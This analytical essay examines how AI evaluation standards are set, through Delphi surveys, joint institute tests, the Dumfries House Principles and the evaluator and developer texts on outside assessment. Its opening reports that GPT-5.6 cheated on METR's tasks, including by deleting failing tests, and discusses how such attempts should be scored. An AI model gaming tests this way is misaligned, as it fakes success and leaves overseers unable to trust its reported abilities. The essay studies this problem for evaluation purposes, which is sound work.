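The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Under METR's usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating attempts as successes put the result well outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable readings. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model, and made the interval very wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

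Each treatment has a rationale. It makes sense to count cheating as failure because someone who hires a programmer wouldn't pay for a solution that deletes the failing tests. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so counting every shortcut as a failure can understate its ability. In a cyberattack test, an unexpected route to the target may itself show the skill the evaluator is looking for.

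The Network's document gives only partial guidance. It describes cheating as scoring highly "without genuinely solving the task", which is an argument against counting it as success. It recommends cutting off internet access when the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment, and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating, with a human check on the scanner. It also advises evaluators to document problems and consider rerunning the affected parts, though that may not help if the model cheats again. The Network doesn't say whether to count the remaining cases as failures or discard them, a choice that moved METR's estimate from 11 hours to 71. In any case, the Network put agent evaluations outside the document's scope.

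The NIST draft does cover agents. In Smith's summary, it also focuses on prevention, advising that protocols guard against models searching for answers online and that evaluators treat internet access as a particularly consequential decision. METR has its own rule for scoring the attempts that get through, but another evaluator could choose a different one without departing from either government text.

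### The reply that purposes differ

The institutes have a good answer to the complaint about X and Y, which is that no single number of attempts suits every evaluation. A bank choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it answers correctly the first time, and allowing ten attempts would overstate that. A security agency needs to know what a patient attacker could achieve, and testing only one attempt would miss most of it. The Network therefore says that scoring should always be comparable, but that how strictly evaluators standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn.

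NIST has taken this approach further in another draft, NIST AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, and NIST intends it to help them measure the impact of their AI systems. ISED warns in its paper on disclosure that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Specific numbers also become outdated. If computing gets cheaper, ten attempts may soon be far fewer than an ordinary attacker would make.

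These are strong reasons against one setting for every test, but they don't rule out a setting for each purpose. The Network could say, for example, that anyone testing for misuse should report the score after one, ten and a hundred attempts. X and Y would both find about 34% at one attempt and, with the same tools and prompts, about the same score at ten. A developer could tie its threshold to one of those scores. The institutes could raise the numbers of attempts every year without forcing the bank to use them.

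Differing purposes also don't explain the METR case. METR had one purpose, one set of tasks and one model, and it still got three different figures. A shared convention for scoring cheating in tests of this kind, or even a duty to report all three figures as METR did, would not have interfered with anybody else's objectives. Such a rule may be missing simply because cheating on this scale is fairly new and evaluators are still learning how to detect it, but the institutes can't attribute its absence to the variety of evaluations.

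Some voluntary arrangements outside the Network already specify much more. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme from July 2026 in which developers submit models to NIST, which tests them on hidden data with common metrics and scoring. The initial tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the scheme doesn't yet address the most severe risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US institute to study requests that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it and keeps the questions private.

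Scores from one such test are much easier to compare than X's and Y's, although a developer still has to decide how to respond to a high score. NIST and Scale could set the tasks and the marking because each runs its own test and doesn't need a rival evaluator's consent, whereas the Network's ten members would have to persuade each other.

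## Whether agreement comes from evidence or from discussion

The Network's members can try to persuade each other by negotiating over a draft, by answering a survey in several rounds, or by running the same test and comparing their results. The finished text may look the same whichever method they use. Suppose a forum settles on ten attempts per task. That number is evidence about models if members chose it because they found that models often solve a task for the first time between the fifth and tenth attempt, but not if it was a compromise between half who wanted five attempts and half who wanted fifteen.

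| | Brokered drafting | Delphi survey | Joint experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | A convener invites the parties and sets the topic | Organisers write a list of statements | Institutes choose a model and a set of tasks |
| What participants do | Comment on successive drafts | Rate the statements anonymously, see the group's answers, and rate them again | Run the tests separately and compare scores |
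| What can change their positions | Arguments, concessions, concern for reputation | Other people's ratings and reasons | The results |
| When it ends | When nobody objects strongly | After a set number of rounds, or when ratings are stable | When they can explain the differences, or run out of time |
| What a participant gives up | Possibly a great deal, if its employer must follow the text | Nothing | Nothing, until someone turns the findings into a rule |

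Forums can use both evidence and discussion to reach agreement. Experts who draft drug guidelines, for example, negotiate over wording but can also cite decades of trial data.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A recent case of brokered drafting began in September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI company leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, and asked them to consider whether they could champion a common set of principles (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). Representatives of government and civil society also attended (D'Cruz, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with the participants (Constantin, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for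 human-centred AI*, 2026). It published ten principles on 4 December, after what LaCasse describes as two months of negotiation (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a weaker source, reports that the companies agreed to the principles but none has formally signed. The foundation's announcement describes people from these companies and Amazon as contributors and doesn't mention signatures. "Contributor" is therefore the safer term, and it implies a weaker commitment than "signatory".

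The principles call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, for prudence at the frontier, and for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Freedom Bunker describes two clauses that are more specific. One says that only humans may decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. The other says that red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. None of the clauses in these accounts specifies how to test a model, report a result or respond to a score. The foundation's announcement mentions testing in a comment from Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who said engineers must turn the principles into practice by testing, verifying and monitoring systems.

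A red line on bioweapons is hard to apply without an evaluation standard. The reported principles are less specific about bioweapons than the policies of six leading companies, which already base their biological thresholds on how much a model helps novices.

The participants weren't trying to write an evaluation standard, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure. The foundation says the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about values, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Separately, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister calls for an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and promises that AISI will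 publish details of new international standards for discussion.

The case is more useful for showing how a broker gets people to agree. In WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI attributed the king's success partly to the prestige of Buckingham Palace and partly to Britain's independence from the two leading AI powers. These advantages can bring rivals into talks and make it embarrassing to leave, but they can't help anyone work out, for example, how many attempts a cyber test needs.

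Confidential talks also hide how the parties came to agree. The king acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but outsiders can't tell what the disagreements were about or whether anyone resolved them with evidence. Around the time of the September meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that responsibility for safe deployment belongs to each company rather than to a coordinated pause. A participant who wanted a common threshold would probably have had to overcome that objection. Perhaps nobody proposed one, or someone did and soon dropped it. Secrecy may also make it easier for a company to concede a point, because its competitors and investors never hear that it resisted.

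### How a Delphi survey works

The Delphi method is meant to reduce the influence of prestige and negotiating skill. RAND developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s to study whether experts agree. Participants answer separately and anonymously, so a junior researcher's rating counts as much as a famous professor's, and nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.

One of the first published examples was an experiment by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, which RAND had run in the early 1950s. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The organisers sent further questionnaires, asked for the experts' reasoning, and passed on some of the information that the experts had used or requested. By the end, the highest estimate was only about twice the lowest, but nobody could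 check whether the estimates had become more accurate.

Suppose the organisers of a survey on evaluation practice ask 20 experts to rate the statement "evaluators should allow at least ten attempts per task", having decided that 75% approval counts as consensus. In the first round, 12 experts (60%) approve. The organisers then show everyone the result and a summary of the reasons on each side. In the second round, 16 (80%) approve, and the organisers report a consensus.

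Four people have changed their minds, and the percentage doesn't show why. They may have learned from the comments that scores based on fewer attempts are unreliable, in which case the second result reflects better-informed judgments than the first. But if they only noticed that they were in the minority, the 80% result provides no more evidence than the 60% result did.

Approval can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 12 of 20 participants approve in the first round and four of the eight opponents don't return for the second, approval rises from 60% to 75%. Dropout is common in surveys with several rounds. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round survey of European experts on AI governance, the group of academics in AI governance, law and ethics shrank from eight to six. There is no sign that the two who left were dissenters, but in such a small group, losing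 two people can easily move a percentage past a threshold.

The 75% in the example is also a convention. In a 2014 review of 100 Delphi studies, Ivan Diamond and colleagues found that 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Among those that used a percentage of agreement, the median threshold was 75%. An organiser who hasn't chosen a threshold in advance can look at the results and pick one that most statements pass.

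*Governing rapid technological change* avoids part of this problem by sorting answers into high, medium and low levels of consensus. It used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method for studying disagreement, with a first round designed to find the issues on which its 29 experts disagreed most. A forum on evaluation standards could run such a survey before drafting to learn which clauses would need evidence and which would need only editing.

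### Why participants revise their answers

Experiments have found both conformity and learning. In a study published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant used a Delphi survey to collect views on goals for the education school at the University of Virginia. They included a bogus goal, which participants at first rated among the least important. They then falsely told participants that the group had rated it highly. In the next round, participants rated it well above average. Because the feedback was false, the shift can't have come from anything their colleagues knew.

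Gene Rowe and George Wright compared kinds of feedback in a 1996 forecasting experiment. Some participants saw other people's reasons, some saw only a statistical summary of the others' answers, and some answered again without any feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate. This suggests that a Delphi organiser should pass on arguments as well as percentages, and should not treat a large movement towards the average as a sign of success.

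Neither result applies directly to evaluation standards. The education survey deliberately misled its participants, which an honest organiser wouldn't do, although accurate percentages can also make people conform. Rowe and Wright could check forecasts against what happened. Nobody can check in the same way whether evaluators "should" run a pilot, because the answer depends partly on how much a pilot costs and who pays for it. Still, the experiments suggest that readers of a consensus survey need to know not only the final percentages but also how many participants changed their ratings, what reasons they gave, and whether those who left differed from those who stayed.

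### The Evals Consensus study

In 2026 a project called Evals Consensus used the method on AI evaluation. That February, the monthly newsletter AI Evaluation (2026) described the project as a pre-registered protocol with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. According to a summary that circulated on social media, 121 participants in four groups took part in two rounds and agreed on 27 of 32 proposed practices. The groups disagreed about piloting, which means trying a test on a small scale before the main run, and about readiness checks that outsiders can verify.

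A social-media summary is weak evidence for anything beyond the headline result. Whether the 27 practices are procedural or substantive depends on their wording. A statement such as "evaluators should document their elicitation methods" would attract support much more easily than one that set a minimum budget.

The summary described agreement on a practice as "strong" if more than 70% of participants in each of at least two groups approved of it, and "broad" if at least 50% in each of the four groups did. A practice can meet one definition but not the other, as these invented examples show. The last column assumes that the groups are the same size.

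| Approval in the four groups | "Strong" rule | "Broad" rule | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 55%, 30% | Met | Not met | 59% |
| 52%, 52%, 52%, 52% | Not met | Met | 52% |
| 90%, 68%, 68%, 68% | Not met | Met | 74% |
| 75%, 75%, 5%, 5% | Met | Not met | 40% |

The first practice has strong agreement because approval exceeds 70% in two groups, but the agreement isn't broad because only 30% of the fourth group approve. In the last two rows, a practice that most participants reject counts as having strong agreement, but one that nearly three quarters of them support doesn't. Under this rule, "strong" means that approval is high in two groups, which a reader could easily mistake for strong support among everyone.

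The better rule depends on how the result will be used. A regulator deciding what to require might care that evaluators and academics strongly favour a practice, even if developers don't. The broad rule suits a forum that needs every group's consent, since the fourth group in the first row would probably block the clause or ask for softer wording. But even a group in which half the members approve may not consent, because the half that disapproves may include the largest companies.

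Pre-registration can stop organisers from choosing the rule after they have seen the votes, but only if readers can compare the protocol with what the organisers did, including any changes they made.

Group size also matters. If the 121 participants were evenly divided among the four groups, each group had about 30 members, and one vote was worth about 3 percentage points. If 65% of the people a group represents support a practice, a random sample of 30 would still show more than 70% support about 22% of the time. With 32 practices and four groups, some results would probably fall on the wrong side of the 70% threshold by chance.

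The newsletter invited its readers to put themselves forward, however, so the participants weren't a random sample. People who volunteer for a study of evaluation practice may care more about careful evaluation than their colleagues do. If half of all evaluators support a practice and supporters are three times as likely to volunteer, 75% of the volunteers will support it. The study would still be useful, since enthusiasts often know the most about a subject, but it is better evidence of what informed, interested people recommend than of what their organisations would accept.

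The two splits are the part of the summary most relevant to the dispute between the three views. Sceptics expect parties to resist outside checks, and a split over externally verifiable readiness fits that expectation if the companies were reluctant. If the academics were reluctant, perhaps because they doubted that such checks work, the split would count against the sceptics. The split over piloting is harder for sceptics to explain, because piloting doesn't expose a developer to scrutiny, although it does take time.

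### Agreement in the abstract

A 2023 survey shows how easily experts can agree on practices that nobody has yet made specific. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from leading AI labs, academia and civil society about 50 practices for labs trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. On average, 85% of the 51 respondents agreed with each practice. Several practices, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, red teaming and third-party audits of models, each had 98% agreement.

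People from the labs agreed with the statements more, on average, than people from academia or civil society. This fits poorly with a simple version of the sceptics' view, in which companies resist and everyone else presses them. But respondents answered as individuals, and answering required nothing of their employers. Some may also have been endorsing what their own labs already did.

The survey had one round, so nobody revised an answer to fit the group, and conformity during the survey can't explain the high figures. The wording can probably explain them, because people can agree with a general statement while disagreeing about what it requires. For example, one respondent might think an audit means two days with the public version of a model, and another might think it means six weeks with internal records, but both can agree that labs should commission third-party audits. Similarly,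 the two evaluators in the earlier example, who scored the same model at 34% and 61%, could both have agreed that labs should evaluate dangerous capabilities.

Although 98% of experts in the survey agreed with a statement supporting third-party audits, legislators in California and New York later removed a requirement for third-party evaluators from their bills. This suggests that support for a practice can change considerably once the practice becomes burdensome. The legislators weren't bound by the survey, and experts may approve of a practice without wanting a law to require it. Even so, the survey result was a poor guide to whether audits would become compulsory.

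A survey can reduce this problem by stating the trade-off in the question. It could ask whether respondents would support giving evaluators 20 working days of access if this delayed a release by two weeks, instead of asking whether evaluators should have enough time. It could then increase the delay until support fell below half. Respondents would still bear no consequences for their answers, but they would at least be judging the same proposal.

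### The Network's joint tests

In a joint experiment, several institutes test the same model on the same tasks, compare their scores, and look for the choices that explain any differences. They don't have to decide in advance whose method is right.

The International Network ran its first such exercise in November 2024, the month of its launch. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led it. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invents facts when it should rely on a given text. NIST reported that small differences in method can affect the results, as can the techniques testers use to optimise a model, for instance to make it run on less hardware.

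IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on supposedly identical tests commonly vary by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. They traced the difference to the evaluation harness, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers. In their 2023 write-up, the largest LLaMA model scored about 64% with one harness and 49% with another. One harness checked which letter the model gave as its answer, while the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each option.

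Nobody could have found that explanation by negotiating. Two institutes that met with scores of 64% and 49% might have suspected each other of carelessness, or agreed to report a range. Once they knew the cause, they would have had a much easier problem, because either harness would do as long as everyone used the same one, as with the two labs choosing a report format.

Singapore's institute led the second exercise in early 2025. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Both people and a language model judged the answers. A later write-up, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reports that safeguards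 worked better in some languages, and against some harms, than others, and that the automated judge's reliability also varied.

Those difficulties led to recommendations that evaluators adapt translations to the local culture, stress-test the instructions they give an automated judge, and write clearer guidelines for human markers. For instance, a literal translation of an English prompt about tax fraud may refer to a form that doesn't exist in Kenya, and a confused answer to it would be weak evidence about the model's safeguards.

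A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led on cybersecurity. Participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open and closed models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the report on the exercise, says the main aim was to understand methodological problems and that the models' results were secondary.

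As far as outsiders can see, this research influenced the Network's later texts unevenly. The February 2026 consensus that AISI published mentioned languages and cultures. The July guidance left them out, although the second exercise had produced concrete advice. The guidance also left out agents, a year after the third exercise. Its rule on checking automated graders fits what the multilingual test found, but other researchers had also reported unreliable graders, so this doesn't prove that the joint tests led to the rule.

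The exercises also took place under easier conditions than most forums face. The institutes all belong to governments or work closely with them. When they used open-weight models, they didn't need a developer's permission to run a test or publish a score, and no company's release depended on the outcome. Joint tests therefore show that institutes with similar aims can identify why their results differ. It is much less certain that a developer would accept a finding that its own test was too weak.

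### What an experiment could settle

The difference between evaluators X and Y in the earlier example could have come from the number of attempts or from the prompts and tools. To find out which, they could swap the number of attempts, so that X runs its default prompts ten times per task and Y runs its tuned prompts and tools once.

| Test | If attempts explain the gap | If prompts and tools explain it |
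|---|---|---|
| Default prompts, one attempt (X's original test) | 34% | 34% |
| Default prompts, ten attempts | 60% | 36% |
| Tuned prompts and tools, one attempt | 35% | 58% |
| Tuned prompts and tools, ten attempts (Y's original test) | 61% | 61% |

The original reports give only the first and last rows, which are the same in both cases, so the two new tests are needed to tell the cases apart. The expected differences are more than 20 points, large enough to detect when each score has a margin of error of about 7. If attempts explained the gap, a forum would know to standardise them first and debate prompts later. In practice both would probably matter, and they might reinforce each other, since good tools can make extra attempts more useful.

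The swap would not settle whether the forum should use one attempt or ten, because that depends on whom the test is supposed to represent, such as a teenager with a free afternoon or a criminal group with a month. Evidence about real attackers could help, but someone still has to decide which attackers society should guard against.

Many disputes have both parts.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What remains a choice |
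|---|---|---|
| How many attempts to allow | How quickly scores rise with more attempts | Which attacker the test should represent |
| Whether to trust an automated grader | How often it disagrees with experts, and in which direction | How much error is acceptable for the money saved |
| Whether to translate a test | Whether safeguards are weaker in some languages | Which languages get attention first |
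| Which baseline to use for biological help | How well novices do with each set of resources | Whether to measure the change since 2021 or since last year |
| Where to set a threshold | How scores relate to real harm, if anyone can measure it | How many false alarms to accept for each danger caught |

Thresholds are the clearest example. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are truly dangerous. If developers must add safeguards to every model that scores at least 40%, they catch nine of the ten but also delay 18 harmless models. With a threshold of 60%, they catch six and delay three harmless ones. Researchers could in principle estimate these numbers, but they couldn't show that catching three more dangerous models justifies delaying 15 more harmless ones. A company that loses money from delays and a city that might suffer an attack can accept the same figures and still want different thresholds.

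Participants may also present a dispute over values or interests as one over evidence. A company that objects to the cost of ten attempts can call for more research, which can continue indefinitely. A campaigner who wants a lower threshold can claim that it is scientifically necessary. A forum can expose this by asking each side, before the experiment, what result would change its mind. A party that can't name one is probably defending a value or an interest, which it is entitled to do, but more data won't persuade it.

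### Where there are no data yet

Forums can't always wait for experiments. An uplift study of biological weapons has to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, recruit novices, and give them weeks or months to learn. Developers may have released a better model by the time the results are ready. And nobody can run a trial to see how often a capable model would cause a catastrophe.

Expert judgement may be the best information available on such questions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi survey in which 272 experts compared the importance and possible severity of AI risks and judged who should deal with them. A forum with a small budget could reasonably use their answers to choose which evaluations to write first. The answers would be a much weaker basis for setting the score at which a developer must hold back a model, because the experts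 have no record of similar decisions to learn from.

Experts can also be useful when they fail to agree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, help establish which evaluations are the state of the art. The EU's AI Act already refers to that standard without specifying it. If the process showed that no biosecurity evaluation had the support of most specialists, researchers would know where to work, and policymakers would know not to rely on the existing tests. A brokered text is less likely to include such a finding, since the convener wants something everyone can sign.

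Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear and other technological risks, also developed a way to test the experts. They first answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, giving ranges as well as single figures. Experts whose ranges are narrow but usually contain the truth then get more weight on the questions that nobody can check.

Evaluators have many questions they could use to test experts' forecasting. Before a joint test, an institute could ask each expert to predict a new model's score with one attempt and with ten, how much the automated grader will disagree with human graders, and how much worse the safeguards will work in Telugu. The results would arrive within weeks. Experts who predicted them well would deserve more trust when estimating how much a larger budget would help a real attacker, though someone very good at forecasting test scores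 might still be poor at forecasting harm.

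## Where companies and public agencies want different things

A joint test can show how much a model's score rises when evaluators get better tools, but not how many days a company should wait before releasing the model or who should pay the evaluators. A developer and a public agency can accept the same facts and still want different rules on these questions, because a strict rule burdens the developer more than the agency.

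| Choice | What a strict rule costs a developer | What the developer may gain | What a public agency wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the evaluator | Control over who sees unreleased products | A verdict that customers and insurers can believe | An evaluator that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill |
| Access | A greater risk that trade secrets leak | Warning of flaws before attackers find them | Tests of the model without its safeguards |
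| Time before release | Revenue, and ground lost to rivals | Time to fix what the tests reveal | Results before the decision to release |
| Publication | Bad press, clues for rivals, evidence for lawsuits | Credit for good results | Findings it can act on, including bad ones |
| Threshold | A delayed or cancelled release | Rivals that face the same limit | A known result at which somebody must act |

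### Who tests, and on whose terms

Evaluators mainly get access to unreleased models when the company either volunteers it or commissions and pays for the evaluation, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The company controls the terms in both cases. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose its next contract or, if unpaid, its next invitation, so refusing payment removes only the financial pressure. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

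An agency that relies on an evaluator's findings would like to weaken both pressures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they aren't neutral either.

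Developers and evaluators both have secrets to protect when they negotiate access. Developers worry about their training methods and their model weights, which a thief could run without any safeguards. Evaluators worry that developers will train on their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that an evaluator who tests a model through the company's interface hands over its prompts in readable form, and that companies almost never provide the weights instead. Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors have described a method meant to protect both sides' secrets, and tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models.

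Most disputes over access never become public. Developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the terms. An evaluator therefore can't easily find out whether the same company gave a rival better terms, which weakens the evaluator's position when it asks for more access.

### Twenty days or four

The clash of interests is easiest to see in how much time evaluators get. According to AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four, according to its disclosure, as reported by NPR. Other evaluations have been rushed too. SecureBio (2026) had access to test versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and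 an employee of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

A developer can have a sound business reason to refuse more time for testing. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day more than the one it replaces. Extending the test from 4 business days to 20 delays the release by 22 calendar days and costs the developer $220 million. Suppose also that the extra testing has a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw that would otherwise cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The developer's expected saving is $100 million, so it loses money by waiting. But the expected saving to society as a whole is $300 million, so a public agency would want the delay. Both calculations are correct, and better evidence about the 2% might not lead the two to agree.

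A common rule could narrow this gap. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million a day comes from customers the developer would win from rivals. It loses those sales during its own delay, but it keeps its own customers for longer when a rival has to wait. Its net cost falls to $4 million a day, or $88 million in total, which is less than the $100 million it expects to save. Every developer in this position would prefer a 20-day rule for all to no rule, although each would like an exemption for itself. Companies therefore have a reason to negotiate over testing time in a forum, even if none would offer 20 days alone.

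The delay may also cost less than the example suggests, because the developer can send evaluators an early version while it finishes the product. But the evaluators may then test a model that differs from the one the public gets. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the final one, with the same tools and safeguards, and such versions tend to exist only near the release date.

### Findings and thresholds

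A published finding can hurt a developer even if it is accurate. Newspapers may report it, rivals may learn from it, and someone who later sues over an accident may use it to show that the company knew about a danger. But a company that commissioned an independent test and fixed the problems has better evidence that it took care. The developer would therefore like to see the result before deciding whether to release it. An agency wants to see every result, because it would learn very little from a set of reports if companies had removed the bad ones.

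A developer that writes its own threshold can revise it when a model comes close, whereas an agency would generally like the limit fixed before anyone knows the model's score. But an agency that sets a threshold shares the blame if a model below it causes a disaster, or if one above it turns out to be harmless. It may therefore prefer to let the developer choose the number and criticise it afterwards. If so, both sides can be content with a text that contains no common threshold, and resistance from companies only partly explains why it is missing.

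### Two texts on outside evaluation

Companies and evaluators have each written a text on how they should work together. The companies' text, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), sorts outside assessments by purpose. An evaluator may confirm a developer's own result, for example by repeating a test in which the model fell just below a danger threshold. It may use its own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards, to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. Or it may contribute expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biosecurity. This last role isn't really a check on the developer, because the evaluator designs tests for the company's internal use.

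AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event had speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and several universities. It has five headings: sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its own practices under each heading. Some of those practices may go beyond AEF-1's minimum, so the table marks them as SecureBio's.

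| Matter | Frontier Model Forum | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The assessor chooses them in open-ended tests, and reviews the developer's methods in confirmatory ones | The evaluator keeps its autonomy; SecureBio decides its own methods |
| Access | "Only the minimum information necessary"; a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" | Sufficient access; SecureBio requests versions without safety filters or safety training, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate |
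| Time | Some reviews work best with "sufficient time for thorough analysis" | At least 20 business days are often necessary |
| Payment | Leaves funding models to future work | Covers pay that depends on results, and when to stand aside; SecureBio never accepts such pay and discloses its funding |
| Publication | Recommends full reporting, but gives the assessor no right to publish | SecureBio controls its public report; developers can have confidential business information removed, but not bad results |
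| Threshold | Each developer's own | Not among its five headings |

By the four-question test, the Frontier Model Forum's report rules out almost nothing. It lets developers decide whether an outside assessment is appropriate, when it should happen and how deep it should go. Its line about "sufficient time" has the same weakness as the promise in the five-party negotiation example. But the Forum presents the report as a description of current and emerging practice and says that prescribed standards don't yet exist. The report also gives good advice on substance, such as checking whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to build a weapon or only general microbiology.

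AEF-1 does better on two of the four questions. An evaluator that follows it has to give up certain kinds of payment, and its disclosures let outsiders see whether the evaluator got the time and access it needed. Two evaluators that follow AEF-1 could still get very different scores for the same model, because it covers the conditions for testing but leaves the number of attempts, the prompts and the scoring to the evaluator. It also doesn't determine what a developer must do about a bad result.

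The clause about 20 days says "often", so 20 days isn't a strict requirement. SecureBio could test Astra in four business days and still work under AEF-1 because it disclosed the shortfall. SecureBio didn't get more time because of the 20-day figure, but readers of the disclosure can see that it had a fifth of what evaluators consider a common minimum.

### Whether narrower forums write stricter rules

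Both forums have narrow memberships, but only one specified a number, so the variety of interests among members can't by itself explain how specific a text is. Who would bear the cost seems to matter more. Evaluators lose nothing by saying that developers should give them 20 days, while developers would lose revenue. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have different aims for outside assessments, but they all benefit from keeping the choice to themselves.

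This complicates the use of single-interest groups as a comparison. When a group made up only of companies leaves out a period of access, the reason may be that nobody who wanted one was present. The Frontier Model Forum also points to a scientific difficulty, which is that assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. That is a good reason to leave methods open, but it has little bearing on whether an evaluator may publish its findings.

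AEF-1's rules on payment and recusal are more impressive than its 20-day provision because they restrict the people who wrote them. But those people also benefit from the rules. A careful evaluator that refuses contracts that pay more for a favorable result loses work to less scrupulous competitors, so it gains when refusing becomes the norm.

A narrow forum's wording can also spread beyond its members. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance on advanced models to a planned standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It referred the agency to its own reports, including the one on outside assessments. If NIST adopted that wording, official guidance would describe what companies already choose to do. The evaluators' text, AEF-1, already includes specific numbers, but the developers who would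 have to grant the time never agreed to it.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the companies seemed to offer much more than either text asks of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

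Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that neither company mentioned this in its press release. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture's other work might become harder. Nothing suggests that Faculty would hide such a fault, but outsiders reading a favourable report could not rule it out.

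A few days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations, all in a personal capacity. The signatories want companies to use several evaluators that have no other significant business with them, and to give those evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They also ask for direct contact with company boards, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but the condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company would probably exclude Faculty.

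Three days after the letter, researchers at GovAI, a governance research organisation, published more detailed proposals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Tests through an outside interface reveal little about monitoring or permissions. It also recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Unlike most texts on this subject, it sets a reporting frequency that an outsider could check.

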